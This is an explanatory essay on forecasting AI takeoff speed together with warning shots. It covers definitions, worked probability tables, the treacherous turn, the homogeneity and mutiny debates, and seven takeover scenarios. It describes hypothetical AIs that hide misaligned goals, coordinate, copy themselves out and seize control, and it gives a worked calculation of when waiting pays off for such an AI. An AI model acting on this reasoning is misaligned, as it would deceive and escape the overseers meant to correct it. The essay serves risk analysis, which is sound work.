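# Forecasting AI Takeoff Speed and Warning Shots Together

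## What do takeoff speed, warning shot and joint forecast mean?

An AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than humans. People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether it would take years, with many intermediate systems in everyday use, or months, days or less. They also disagree about warning shots, which are AI failures serious enough to alert people to a danger while they can still avert disaster.

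People's views on takeoff speed and warning shots tend to be related. Someone who expects years of powerful but imperfect systems usually expects some of them to fail in public, while someone who expects AI to go quickly from harmless to overwhelming sees little opportunity for such failures. Separate probabilities for a gradual takeoff and a warning shot leave out this connection, so a joint forecast gives a probability to every combination of the two. To make one, forecasters must first define each term, and the literature offers several incompatible definitions.

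### Takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the calendar in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His clock starts when a machine reaches roughly human level and stops when it becomes radically superintelligent. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom also offered a simple equation for the speed:

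Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to increase once AI reached human level, at first because its abilities would attract money and interest. After a point he called crossover, the AI would supply most of the effort itself. He thought recalcitrance would probably fall over the same period, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The main objection in the notes is that this argument seems to assume either that human-level AI is already close to crossover or that growth is explosive even before crossover.

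Any definition that measures takeoff in calendar time has trouble fixing the starting point. AI can beat people at some tasks long before it matches them at others, so "human level" may not correspond to a specific date. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, addresses this by defining takeoff in terms of the share of tasks AI could automate. Takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could automate all of them. Because this starting point can come well before AI reaches human level, the same history could count as a takeoff of several years under Open Philanthropy's definition and several months under Bostrom's.

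In the 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now, so even a slow takeoff would be a drastic change. Takeoff is fast if output doubles within a year without such a four-year interval first. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of competing usages, adds a third possibility, "no takeoff", in which AI arrives but world output never doubles within a year.

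A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could be over in a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. "Gradual takeoff" is a less confusing name for a takeoff that lasts years, with many intermediate systems in use, and "fast takeoff" can then mean one that lasts months or less.

### The objection to measuring takeoff by GDP

Christiano's test appeals to forecasters because economists already estimate world output. Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that the test measures the wrong thing, because what matters for risk is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. AI progress would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but they might come from different abilities and after different delays. To speed up the whole world economy, AI has to become cheap enough to do many people's jobs,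 and firms have to design products, build factories and displace entrenched competitors. But one very expensive system might bring about the point of no return by convincing those in power that a defective safety scheme works.

Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as his historical precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be following the same trend as in antiquity. Growth did not accelerate much until around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on the analogy.

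He also described two futures in which the economic test gives the wrong answer. In one, new technology takes years to spread, so weaker AI systems alarm everyone and make fortunes in some industries without changing world output much. The point of no return passes during this period. When the economy does respond, AI is so advanced that growth jumps from 3% a year to 300%, with no period of 30% growth in between. By this test, the takeoff counts as fast, even though people saw years of visible progress. In the other future, a government requisitions the country's major computing centres and scales up existing designs until it has a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of subjective thought. The system soon neutralises its opposition, but its cost and the restrictions on it hold the economy back, and output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff counts as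 slow, even though almost nobody saw the takeover coming.

Smooth technical progress can also fail the test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose the AI part is 1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows 3% a year. If total output starts at 100, it reaches 112 after one year, 205 after two and 1,108 after three. The first one-year doubling begins shortly after the end of the first year, and output has risen by only about a quarter in the four years before that. Under Christiano's test, this is therefore a fast takeoff, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout.

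Kokotajlo later commented on his own post that the objection had not convinced Christiano, who still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. One reason was that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy each generation before a substantially better one existed. The two disagree mainly about whether deployment can keep pace with invention. Past technologies give Kokotajlo some support. Matthew Barnett replied to the post by quoting a textbook in which the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt explain how the steam engine and the electric dynamo required costly restructuring, which can lower output at first. It is unclear whether AI will need as much restructuring.

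Forecasters can still use the GDP test as long as they don't mistake it for a measure of how much notice people will get. Kokotajlo's remedy is to define slow takeoff partly by whether warning shots occur. This has the opposite drawback, because it makes takeoff speed and warning shots related by definition.

### Speed and discontinuity

A discontinuity is a sudden jump in capability, though writers often use "discontinuous" as if it meant "fast". *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reproduces a measurable definition from the researcher Katja Grace: a discontinuity occurs when an advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would suggest. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. If a score has risen by 10 points a year and one new system adds 50 at once, the discontinuity is five years. The measurement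 depends on a judgement about which past trend to extend. For example, someone who extrapolated from progress in the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated progress in the nineteenth.

Takeoff can be fast without such a jump. An AI system that speeds up AI research may improve rapidly but continuously, so the textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, treats slow continuous and fast continuous takeoff as separate cases. A jump can also precede a gradual takeoff, if one breakthrough suddenly brings AI to human level and further progress then takes years.

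*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the arguments about AI risk, separates jumps from a third idea, the intelligence explosion, in which AI accelerates its own improvement until progress becomes almost vertical over a wide range. Its summary of four positions shows how someone can accept one of these ideas without accepting the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that AI could become uncontrollable very quickly, and Robin Hanson, an economist, has debated him on this since 2008.

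| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | A sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump around human level, apart from self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Economic growth once the technology matures | Ever faster, with no significant intermediate doublings | Ever faster, with complete intermediate doublings of about a year | Output doubles every few weeks or months | Output doubles over years or longer |

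Christiano expects an explosion without a discontinuity. Hanson expects neither, but still expects the economy to double several times a year or more. Warning shots depend on how long people live alongside dangerous but beatable systems, so forecasting only whether there will be a discontinuity leaves out much of what matters for predicting warning shots.

### Who expects which takeoff

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes regular updates to its forecasts. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, was a fast takeoff in which a superhuman coder, an AI researcher and superintelligence all arrived within months of one another in 2027. The group then rebuilt its forecasting method, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before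 that point.

In 2026 the group moved its dates back towards the present. Its central milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group shortened its timelines slightly again, and its forecasters reported somewhat more confidence in them.

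These forecasts are about timelines, meaning when takeoff starts. In the group's model, takeoff speed is the time between the automated coder and superintelligence, and that time could be long or short even if takeoff starts earlier. News reports that "timelines have shortened" therefore do not show that forecasters now expect a faster takeoff.

People in the two camps are also less certain than the labels suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an older account of their debate, treats Christiano as the leading gradualist but notes that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Someone with those odds needs a view on warning shots under both fast and gradual takeoff.

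### Warning shots and severity levels

A warning shot is an AI failure, short of irreversible catastrophe, that visibly shows a danger of more capable systems. The phrase is slightly misleading because an AI system can fail this way without anyone intending a warning. A commenter named Ofer pointed out to Kokotajlo, who agreed, that a person fires an ordinary warning shot on purpose to communicate a threat.

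Each part of the definition excludes some incidents. If a company conceals an incident, nobody outside the company is warned. A crash caused by a faulty sensor is a failure, but it may reveal nothing about what more capable AI would do. Misuse is the hardest case to classify. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, describes a hypothetical terrorist who uses AI to create a devastating bioweapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they should hurry to build better defences. A forecasting question has to specify in advance whether such an event counts, or people will argue about it afterwards.

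A warning shot can also be defined by either the event or the reaction to it. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies uses the term for major events that raise more alarm about AI. The same page lists many signs that had already appeared by August 2025, including models that cheated on coding problems and models that tried to escape in laboratory settings, and describes the world's response as "a collective shrug". If alarm is part of the definition, those episodes hardly qualify. The event-based definition is easier to work with because forecasters can consider separately whether a failure will happen and whether anyone will act on it.

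Failures also differ enormously in scale, so a probability for "a warning shot" is hard to interpret without a severity level. A workable scale has four steps:

| Severity level | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage | Small losses, mostly of money or trust | An assistant deletes a customer's records and reports that the job went well |
| Serious wrongdoing | Harm of a kind that the law would punish in a person | An accounting system diverts company funds and falsifies the books |
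| Major public harm | Deaths or very large losses, and worldwide news | An AI agent shuts down a region's power grid to stop its operators from interfering |
| Failed takeover attempt | A system tries to seize lasting control and people stop it | An AI copies itself to outside servers and captures part of a state's military before people regain control |

Laboratory demonstrations that harm nobody fall below the first step. The upper steps need numerical thresholds so that forecasters can agree on when an event has reached them. A study quoted in a comment on *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, another LessWrong post, set its threshold at 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. The death threshold is much harder to reach than the damage threshold, since a single bad software failure could cost billions without killing anyone.

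Phrasing questions about severity as "this level or worse" makes it easy to check whether a set of answers is coherent, because the probabilities should never rise as severity increases.

### Joint forecasts

Suppose a forecaster has chosen a definition of takeoff speed, a severity level for warning shots and a period within which the warning shot must occur. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that a takeoff happens and is either gradual or fast. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

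The forecaster gives a gradual takeoff a probability of 0.70, which leaves 0.30 for a fast one. These are marginal probabilities, meaning that each is the probability of one event regardless of whether the other occurs. The forecaster then gives a warning shot a probability of 0.80 if takeoff is gradual and 0.20 if it is fast. These are conditional probabilities, meaning that each is the probability of one event given that another occurs. A conditional table lists these probabilities for each type of takeoff.

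Multiplication combines the two kinds of number:

P(gradual and warning shot) = P(gradual) × P(warning shot, given gradual) = 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56

The same step for the other three combinations fills in the joint distribution:

| Illustrative numbers | Warning shot | No warning shot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeoff | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Fast takeoff | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

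The four inner cells cover every possibility and add up to 1. The totals are called marginal probabilities because they sit in the table's margins. The forecaster never stated an overall probability for a warning shot, but we can get it by adding two cells, 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. Dividing a cell by its row total recovers the conditional probability. For a warning shot given a gradual takeoff, that is 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80.

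The 0.80 is the probability of a warning shot if takeoff is gradual, while the 0.56 is the probability that takeoff will be gradual and a warning shot will occur. Neither number shows whether one event causes the other. The forecaster might have chosen 0.80 because they expect a long takeoff to give flawed systems more time to fail in public, or because they expect a public failure to lead governments to slow the takeoff down.

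## Why do people who expect a gradual takeoff also expect warning shots?

The forecaster in the last example gave a warning shot an 80% chance in a gradual takeoff and a 20% chance in a fast one. People with views like this usually rely on four premises:

- A gradual takeoff lasts longer, so there is more time for something to go wrong.
- During that time, companies put many flawed AI systems into wide use.
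- For a good part of it, AI systems can do serious harm but cannot yet defeat the people who would stop them.
- Some of those systems do the harm where people can see it, instead of waiting until they can win.

Only the premise about time follows from the meaning of "gradual", and people who expect a fast takeoff dispute the other premises. The dispute is mostly about whether AI systems will spend long in a stage where they are dangerous but beatable, and how they would behave during it.

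### Weaker systems before stronger ones

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI first. He expected this worse version to transform the world too, with almost as much effect on economic growth and military strength.

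He expects wide use because it would be profitable. Suppose a developer can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that transformed the world but couldn't take it over, and then collected enormous profits for six months. Investors would be unlikely to pass that up.

Expecting warning shots from a gradual takeoff also requires assuming that weaker systems have weaker versions of the dangerous faults. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued for this in a 2018 conversation with Daniel Filan, when both were graduate students. He said that if nobody has tested for some dangerous ability, the first system to have it will be the weakest one that could. Its developers will notice it doing very minor damage, switch it off, write a new test and fix the problem. Filan doubted that ordinary testing would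 be enough, because an AI might be trying to pass the test, and developers who keep trying designs until one passes may only have found one that can pass without being safe.

Shah later made up an example of this kind of failure. A company adapts a language model to take orders and payments in restaurants. One customer mentions a painful break-up, and the system gives him his meal for free. Two days later the trick still works, the losses have reached millions of dollars, and the company takes the system down. After a few months its engineers find the cause. In training, the system could influence the tip but not the price of the meal, so it learned to value tips 100 times as much as other money. It gave meals away because people who trick a machine out of a meal often feel guilty and tip well. Safety researchers recognise the failure as a case of a general problem, in which a system's abilities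 carry over to a new setting but its intended goal does not.

Kokotajlo had asked for such an example because he kept imagining AI systems that were either clever enough to hide their treachery until it was too late or too stupid for the problem to arise at all. The restaurant system shows that a stupid system can have a real alignment failure, but it is less clear that anyone would learn about takeover from it. Shah answered that the worse problems are unlikely, or will appear before superintelligence, or will have milder versions from which researchers can extrapolate. It would be hard to extrapolate from free meals to a system that deceives its developers, and a company could easily conclude that it just needed a smarter system.

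More recent writing gives the gradualists some support. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that early arguments about AI safety often assumed things would go quickly from seeming fine to being lost, with no meaningful warning. According to the post, this assumption is weaker now, partly because AI abilities have turned out to be jagged, meaning strong in some areas and weak in others. A jagged system could be capable enough to attempt something serious but still fail.

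### The treacherous turn

The best-known reason to expect no warning is the treacherous turn, which Bostrom described in *Superintelligence*. An AI whose goals conflict with those of its developers has reason to behave well while it is weak, since they would shut it down or change it if it behaved badly. Once it is strong enough to win, it no longer has that reason, and it turns on them. Good behaviour during testing is then weak evidence of safety, because a safe AI and a patient hostile one would both pass.

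Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated a version of this in writing. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI able to hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators will come before one able to hide everything, though perhaps by only two hours. He did not expect the earlier AI to try anything, because it would not want to be caught. So AIs' behaviour can change suddenly even if their ability to conceal it improves gradually.

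He thought the early signs might even look encouraging. A system that partly understands its situation will start to avoid actions that its operators would detect as bad, and most operators will be pleased that it knows what they dislike. The operators may also have their own reasons to keep quiet. If their system's abilities would attract unwelcome attention but are not yet good enough for their purposes, they too will wait.

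How much an AI gains by waiting depends on how fast its prospects improve, and this connects the treacherous turn to takeoff speed. Here is a simple version with invented numbers. An AI has a 5% chance of seizing control today, and it loses everything if it fails or if its developers replace it first. In a fast takeoff, its chance might rise to 95% in three months. Waiting is then the better choice unless the risk of replacement in those three months exceeds about 95%:

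0.95 × (1 − risk of replacement) > 0.05

In a gradual takeoff, the same three months might raise the AI's chance of success only from 5% to 6%. The AI then does better to act now if the risk of being replaced while it waits exceeds about 17%. Companies often replace and retrain their models, and *Preparing for a warning shot* lists changes to model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) among its reasons to doubt the old assumption. A gradual takeoff could therefore produce more failed attempts even if its AI systems were just as calculating. However, the argument requires an AI that sees replacement as a loss, and an AI with a 5% chance might also settle for smaller aims that its developers would never notice.

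Yudkowsky also doubts that people would react to a warning. In a 2017 essay, he argued that there will be no fire alarm for advanced AI. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable for everyone to leave the building at once, and he expected no event in AI to do the same. In his debate with Christiano, he pictured people privately wondering whether he had been right, while it remained unacceptable to wonder aloud. Under an event-based definition of warning shots, this argument lowers their expected benefit but not their probability.

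### How long would AI be dangerous but beatable?

Even a careless AI will give no warning if it goes from harmless to unstoppable in a week. In the debate, Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect the dangerous stage between the two to be short, all cases where a small change in design produced a large change in effect. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of human brain machinery but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. In a nuclear reactor, the chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more, and grows if it leads to 1.001. He thought an AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold. He mainly expected the economy to keep growing by about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

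The essay *The Problem* also argues that the human-level stage would be short, and it gives the board game Go as an example. Within about a year, AI went from never having won a match against any human professional to never losing one against the best. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, took three days to go from knowing nothing about the game to playing far better than any human. If AI passed through the human range this quickly at everything, people would have very little time to watch dangerous but beatable systems fail.

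Christiano answered that Go had been a neglected problem, and that progress jumped because a large laboratory took over from individual programmers. Even so, he estimated that the jump equalled only a few years of ordinary progress. He expected advanced AI to arrive in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars, where nobody could gain a similar lead. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise by playing itself millions of times. That kind of practice is much harder to arrange for running a company or seizing a country. Go therefore shows that AI can cross the human range quickly in one domain, but it is weak evidence that AI will do so in all domains at once.

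Christiano also had a general reason to expect weaker versions of any dangerous system to come first. He argued that if the final system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, so the explosion would have started with the earlier system. Around the time AI matched human output, he expected its impact to double in about a year, whereas Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply weeks or less.

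His version of a gradual takeoff still speeds up a great deal. He once described AI research accelerating, with doubling times of 12, 6 and then 3 months. If that pattern continued, the whole sequence would take 24 months, and every doubling after the third would fall in the last three months. The early systems would exist for much longer than the late ones, so a gradualist who accepts this picture should expect most warnings to come from relatively weak AI.

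The two also disagreed about whether intermediate systems would be widely used. Yudkowsky thought that regulation would keep most of them off the market, and that the best prototypes would be far ahead of anything on sale. In his example, the company that ends the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but regulators would not have approved the car until a few years after the world ended. Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors as areas where AI could be useful, and thought it improbable that every government would refuse to allow it. If Yudkowsky is right, AI systems may still fail during a long takeoff, but they will mostly fail inside laboratories, and the public may never hear about it.

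Christiano and Yudkowsky did not settle their disagreement. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted extraordinary events at the end and nothing unusual beforehand, which left them little to bet on. But Yudkowsky accepted that warnings were possible. He gave the example of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and said that nobody needed to crash a small plane and kill 100 people first, though an earlier event like that would not have surprised him at all. Someone who shares his view should give warning shots a low probability in a fast takeoff, but has no reason to put it near zero.

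Yudkowsky's later position also leaves room for warning shots. On the website for their book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, he and Nate Soares answer "Maybe" to the question of whether there will be any, which they consider hard to predict. They are confident only that a superintelligence would give no warning, so any warning would have to come from a much less capable AI. They also do not expect harm to grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, and AI systems may never do anything unmistakably alarming while they are still too weak to be a threat.

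Gradualists and the book's website can therefore agree that most warnings would come from weak systems. Shah expected developers to find the fault and fix it. The website compares AI with Apollo 1, the spacecraft in which a cabin fire killed the crew in 1967. NASA engineers understood the craft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven craft later sent to land on the moon did so. Developers cannot trace an AI's faults this way, according to the website, because they train its behaviour instead of designing it piece by piece. When an AI misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour is rare. This argument concerns what people would learn from a warning shot, so someone could accept it and still think a warning shot is very likely.

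### A constant-rate model

The premise about time is simple enough to put into an equation. Suppose serious incidents happen at random, at the same average rate throughout takeoff, and one incident makes the next no more or less likely. Divide the takeoff into n short intervals. The chance of an incident in each is about rate × duration / n, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is

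(1 − rate × duration / n)ⁿ

As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rate × duration), where exp is the exponential function. The probability of at least one serious incident is whatever remains:

P = 1 − exp(−rate × duration)

At a rate of 0.54 incidents a year, or roughly one every 22 months, rate × duration is 1.62 for a three-year takeoff, and P is about 80%. For a five-month takeoff, which lasts 0.417 years, rate × duration is 0.225 and P is about 20%. The rate and durations were chosen to match the conditional probabilities in the illustrative table, and 0.54 is not an estimate from real incidents. The match does show that someone could hold those two very different probabilities because of the difference in length alone, without believing anything special about AI behaviour in either kind of takeoff.

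Tom Davidson's 2023 model, described in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, puts about three years between 20% and 100% automation, much the same thresholds as in Open Philanthropy's definition. In the model, significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Four years at the same rate would give P of about 88%. However, many of those incidents would involve systems far below human level, since the count starts at the 20% threshold.

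The severity level changes how strongly takeoff speed and warning shots are connected. The table below uses the same two durations with different rates, and the numbers are again invented.

| Incidents per year | Five-month takeoff | Three-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | Over 99% |
| 0.54 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 14% |

Takeoff speed changes the chance of a warning shot by the most percentage points when incidents are neither common nor very rare. People should expect a common incident, as minor damage might be, at either speed, and should probably not expect a very rare one, as a failed takeover attempt might be, even though a three-year takeoff makes it about seven times as likely. Forecasters who disagree about how strongly takeoff speed and warning shots are connected may just be thinking of different severity levels.

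The model leaves out the other three premises. Wide use would affect the rate. If companies deploy ten times as many systems, there should be more incidents a year, so a gradual takeoff may have a higher rate as well as a longer duration. The dangerous but beatable stage would affect the duration, because only the time that AI spends in that stage should count. In Christiano's accelerating sequence, a constant rate of 0.54 gives a 61% chance of an incident during the first 21 months and only 13% during the last three, when the most capable systems appear.

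The treacherous turn would lower the rate of serious incidents. Suppose concealment prevented three quarters of the incidents people would otherwise see. The rate would fall to 0.135 a year, and the chance of a warning shot would be about 33% in a three-year takeoff and 5% in a five-month one. A warning shot would still be much more likely in a gradual takeoff, but even someone certain of a gradual takeoff should then expect not to see one.

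## Can takeoff be gradual without warning shots, or fast with them?

The forecaster in the illustrative table gave a 14% chance to a gradual takeoff without a warning shot and a 6% chance to a fast takeoff with one. Both combinations go against the usual link between gradual takeoff and warning shots, but neither is far-fetched. During a long takeoff, AIs might seem to behave well because they are waiting for a better chance to misbehave, because people are measuring the wrong things, or because they really are safe. A five-month takeoff could still produce alarming failures if such failures depend on how much AI changes rather than how long the change takes.

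### Similar AIs might all wait

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described how a gradual takeoff could happen without warnings. His argument rests on homogeneity, or how similar the AIs in use are. According to MIRI's newsletter, he claimed that the first AI systems with general intelligence are likely to be very similar to one another.

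He had several reasons to expect this. Training an advanced AI should cost far more than running it, so a company that trains one can afford to run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to pay for access than to train their own. A government that refuses to depend on a foreign system will probably copy a design that has already worked, because a failed training run would be expensive. Developers will also use the first advanced AIs to help build later ones, which may then have similar goals.

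This doesn't require a fast takeoff or even a single dominant company. Many organisations could use AI for years while it improved steadily. But the AIs would probably all be aligned to about the same degree, so either nearly all of them would pursue what people want or almost none would. If they were misaligned and good at hiding it, they would have little reason to act separately, because an AI that expects its replacement to share its goals loses little by waiting. If they later acted together, people would find it much harder to recover. Hubinger therefore thought a warning shot for deception was unlikely.

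Rohin Shah, who invented the restaurant example, doubted that the AIs would be similarly aligned. He expected them to share algorithms but be trained further for different jobs, and he thought alignment would depend heavily on that further training. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, further training mostly determines which task it does and doesn't change its underlying aims.

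*Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, an essay that draws on conversations with Kokotajlo and others about Davidson's model, imagines an intermediate case in which three to ten large companies each have their own base model. All copies of one company's model might share the same values, while different companies' models would have slightly different ones. Each company's AIs could then wait together, but they would have to worry about what the other companies' AIs might do.

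Shah's other objection was about capability. He said that even if all AIs were equally misaligned, Hubinger's argument needed the AIs as a group to jump from barely being able to deceive anyone to being able to carry out a coordinated takeover. Shah thought the standard arguments against a jump in one system's abilities worked just as well against a jump in their combined abilities. Without a jump, there should be a period when AIs try to deceive people and fail.

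### The mutiny example

Kokotajlo answered that no jump was necessary. He separated three skills: deceiving people, judging the chances of a successful takeover, and taking over. All three can improve gradually. If AIs become good at deception and at judging their chances before they become good at taking over, they will avoid attempts they would lose, so the first attempt anyone sees will probably succeed.

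As a hypothetical timeline, suppose AIs become able to hide their intentions in year 1, to judge their chances of winning in year 2, and to defeat humanity in year 4. Between years 2 and 4, they know they are too weak to win, so they hide their intentions and wait. Now suppose they cannot judge their chances until year 5. Some of them may well try to take over in year 3 and fail. Progress is gradual in both cases, but the abilities arrive in a different order.

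Kokotajlo compared this with a mutiny. A ship's captain who suspects his crew should not expect small, failed mutinies first. Crew members who want to mutiny have the sense to keep quiet until morale is low, the captain is widely disliked and enough of them know that the others feel the same way. The captain may get no warning even though nothing on the ship has changed suddenly.

The mutiny comparison shows that a gradual build-up can end in a surprise. But a real mutineer has to find out who else would join, and anyone he approaches might tell the captain. Copies of one AI might be able to predict one another's behaviour without asking. The comparison is more convincing if Hubinger is right about homogeneity, because a varied group of AIs would have to take more risks to organise.

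Shah accepted that there might be no failed takeover attempt before a successful one, but he didn't think this was particularly relevant to predicting the future. He used "warning shots" to mean AIs deceiving people for smaller gains. Humans do this all the time without waiting until they can take over the world. For example, an AI might trick a chief executive into giving it all of a company's money, then spend it on something else.

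Kokotajlo replied that the chief executive would want the money back and would probably have the AI shut down, so the AI would gain little. He allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that used the money to set up a copy of itself in North Korea, where the executive couldn't reach it. He expected incidents like this by default in a slow takeoff with many different AIs, but he thought other kinds of takeoff were more likely.

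### How much of the dispute is about severity?

The three often meant different events by "warning shot". Kokotajlo had assumed that a warning shot would have to kill someone or cost millions of dollars. Shah counted anything that could help create a consensus among experts, including a fault that developers found during training. He counted as a minor warning shot a well-known program that learned to collect points in a boat-racing game without racing properly. Hubinger wanted obvious real-world harm from an AI already in use. He compared laboratory findings to studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory, which is different from having Chernobyl as an example.

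These standards affect how much homogeneity matters. Shah listed five ways people might get a warning about deception:

- An AI too incompetent to count as aligned or misaligned does something bad.
- A misaligned AI tries to deceive people but bungles it.
- A misaligned AI is about to be replaced, so it tries a plan that it knows will probably fail.
- A person convincingly demonstrates that an AI is misaligned.
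- Another AI demonstrates it.

Shah thought homogeneity made only the last of these less likely. Hubinger thought it also reduced the chance of bungled plans and desperate ones, since similar AIs could coordinate and would expect similar successors. He agreed that it didn't make demonstrations by people less likely, but he wouldn't call a demonstration a warning shot if the AI hadn't harmed anyone.

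They disagreed mainly about the middle of the severity scale, where an AI does visible harm without trying to take over. Kokotajlo asked Shah whether a gradual takeoff might plausibly include no obvious, real-world harm from deception. Shah said no, and gave lower probabilities for more severe warning shots. There was more agreement about the two ends of the scale. At the severe end, Shah and Kokotajlo both accepted that there might be no failed takeover attempt, even without a discontinuity. At the mild end, Hubinger and Shah both expected homogeneity to make little difference to what developers find in the laboratory.

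### Seven takeover scenarios

A gradual takeoff can pass without warnings even if AIs do not conspire. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven stories in which people lose control to AI. It classifies a scenario as fast if AI capabilities jump suddenly over a very short period, so the classification depends on discontinuity as well as speed. The table sorts the stories by speed and by how many disasters people would see before it was too late.

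| Scenario | Speed | How people lose control | Visible disasters beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One AI rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes over | Few or none |
| Flash economy | Fast | Several AIs become superintelligent within months and run whole industries | Few, and the first year seems wonderful |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Gradual | AIs pursue targets that are easy to measure and slowly gain influence | Few |
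| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | AIs make the world look good to people, and eventually seize the sensors | Many small ones, which people patch |
| Production web | Gradual | AIs maximise production and use up resources that people need | More, and more severe |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Gradual | AIs with unintended goals seek influence, then take control during a crisis | Probably a worsening series |
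| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | Gradual | One AI pulls ahead of its rivals and defeats everyone | Not specified |

"What failure looks like, part 1", a story by Christiano, is a clear example of a gradual takeoff with few warnings. People train AIs to improve things they can measure, such as the number of reported crimes or how satisfied people say they are with their lives. The AIs become very good at this, but the numbers gradually stop reflecting what people wanted. AIs gain more and more influence, and there is no particular day on which people lose control.

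Clarke and Martin explain the lack of accidents by comparing an AI's training target to a window onto the world. In this story the window is large and detailed, so the measurements would show anything obviously terrible that an AI did. Training therefore discourages such actions, and the world continues to look good to the people watching it.

"Another (outer) alignment failure story", also by Christiano, has a smaller window for warnings. In one example, a factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report that doesn't correspond to any revenue. People discover the fraud, add sensors or penalise collusion, and become more confident than they should be. In Andrew Critch's "Production web", AIs pursue output without trying to please people, so training discourages even fewer accidents. Better measurements can therefore remove many of the warnings without removing the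 underlying problem.

The ranking depends on when companies start using the AIs. Clarke and Martin assume that this happens before the AIs can work out that an accident would get them shut down. They find this plausible because companies want to make money as soon as they can. But if AIs could plan far ahead from the start, the factory and its auditors would realise that people would probably discover the fraud, and might never attempt it. "What failure looks like, part 2" would change even more. AIs that would otherwise cause a series of worsening disasters might behave perfectly until the final crisis.

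The stories in the table aren't a representative sample, so counting rows would not give a probability. People wrote them to show different ways things could go wrong. They do show that a forecaster can expect a gradual takeoff to produce no warning shots without believing in a sudden jump or a secret plan.

### When incidents depend on capability or deployment

A fast takeoff has fewer warnings under the constant-rate model because that model counts incidents per year. It is just as easy to count them per unit of capability. Perhaps each substantial improvement gives AIs new abilities that developers haven't tested properly, and failures happen soon after people start using them. Suppose capability has to double a fixed number of times between human-level AI and AI far beyond it. Then the probability of at least one serious incident is

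P = 1 − exp(−incidents per doubling × number of doublings)

The duration of takeoff no longer appears in the equation. With eight doublings and an average of 0.2 incidents per doubling, the exponent is −1.6 and P is about 80%, whether the doublings take three years or five months. In the shorter takeoff, about seven times as many incidents happen per month.

Some incidents may depend on capability and others on time. For example, criminals need time to learn how to exploit a system, even if the system stops improving. The table below keeps the probability for a three-year takeoff at 80% and changes only the assumption about what produces incidents. All the numbers are invented.

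| What incidents depend on | Three-year takeoff | Five-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 80% | 20% |
| Time and capability, equally in the three-year case | 80% | 60% |
| Capability alone | 80% | 80% |

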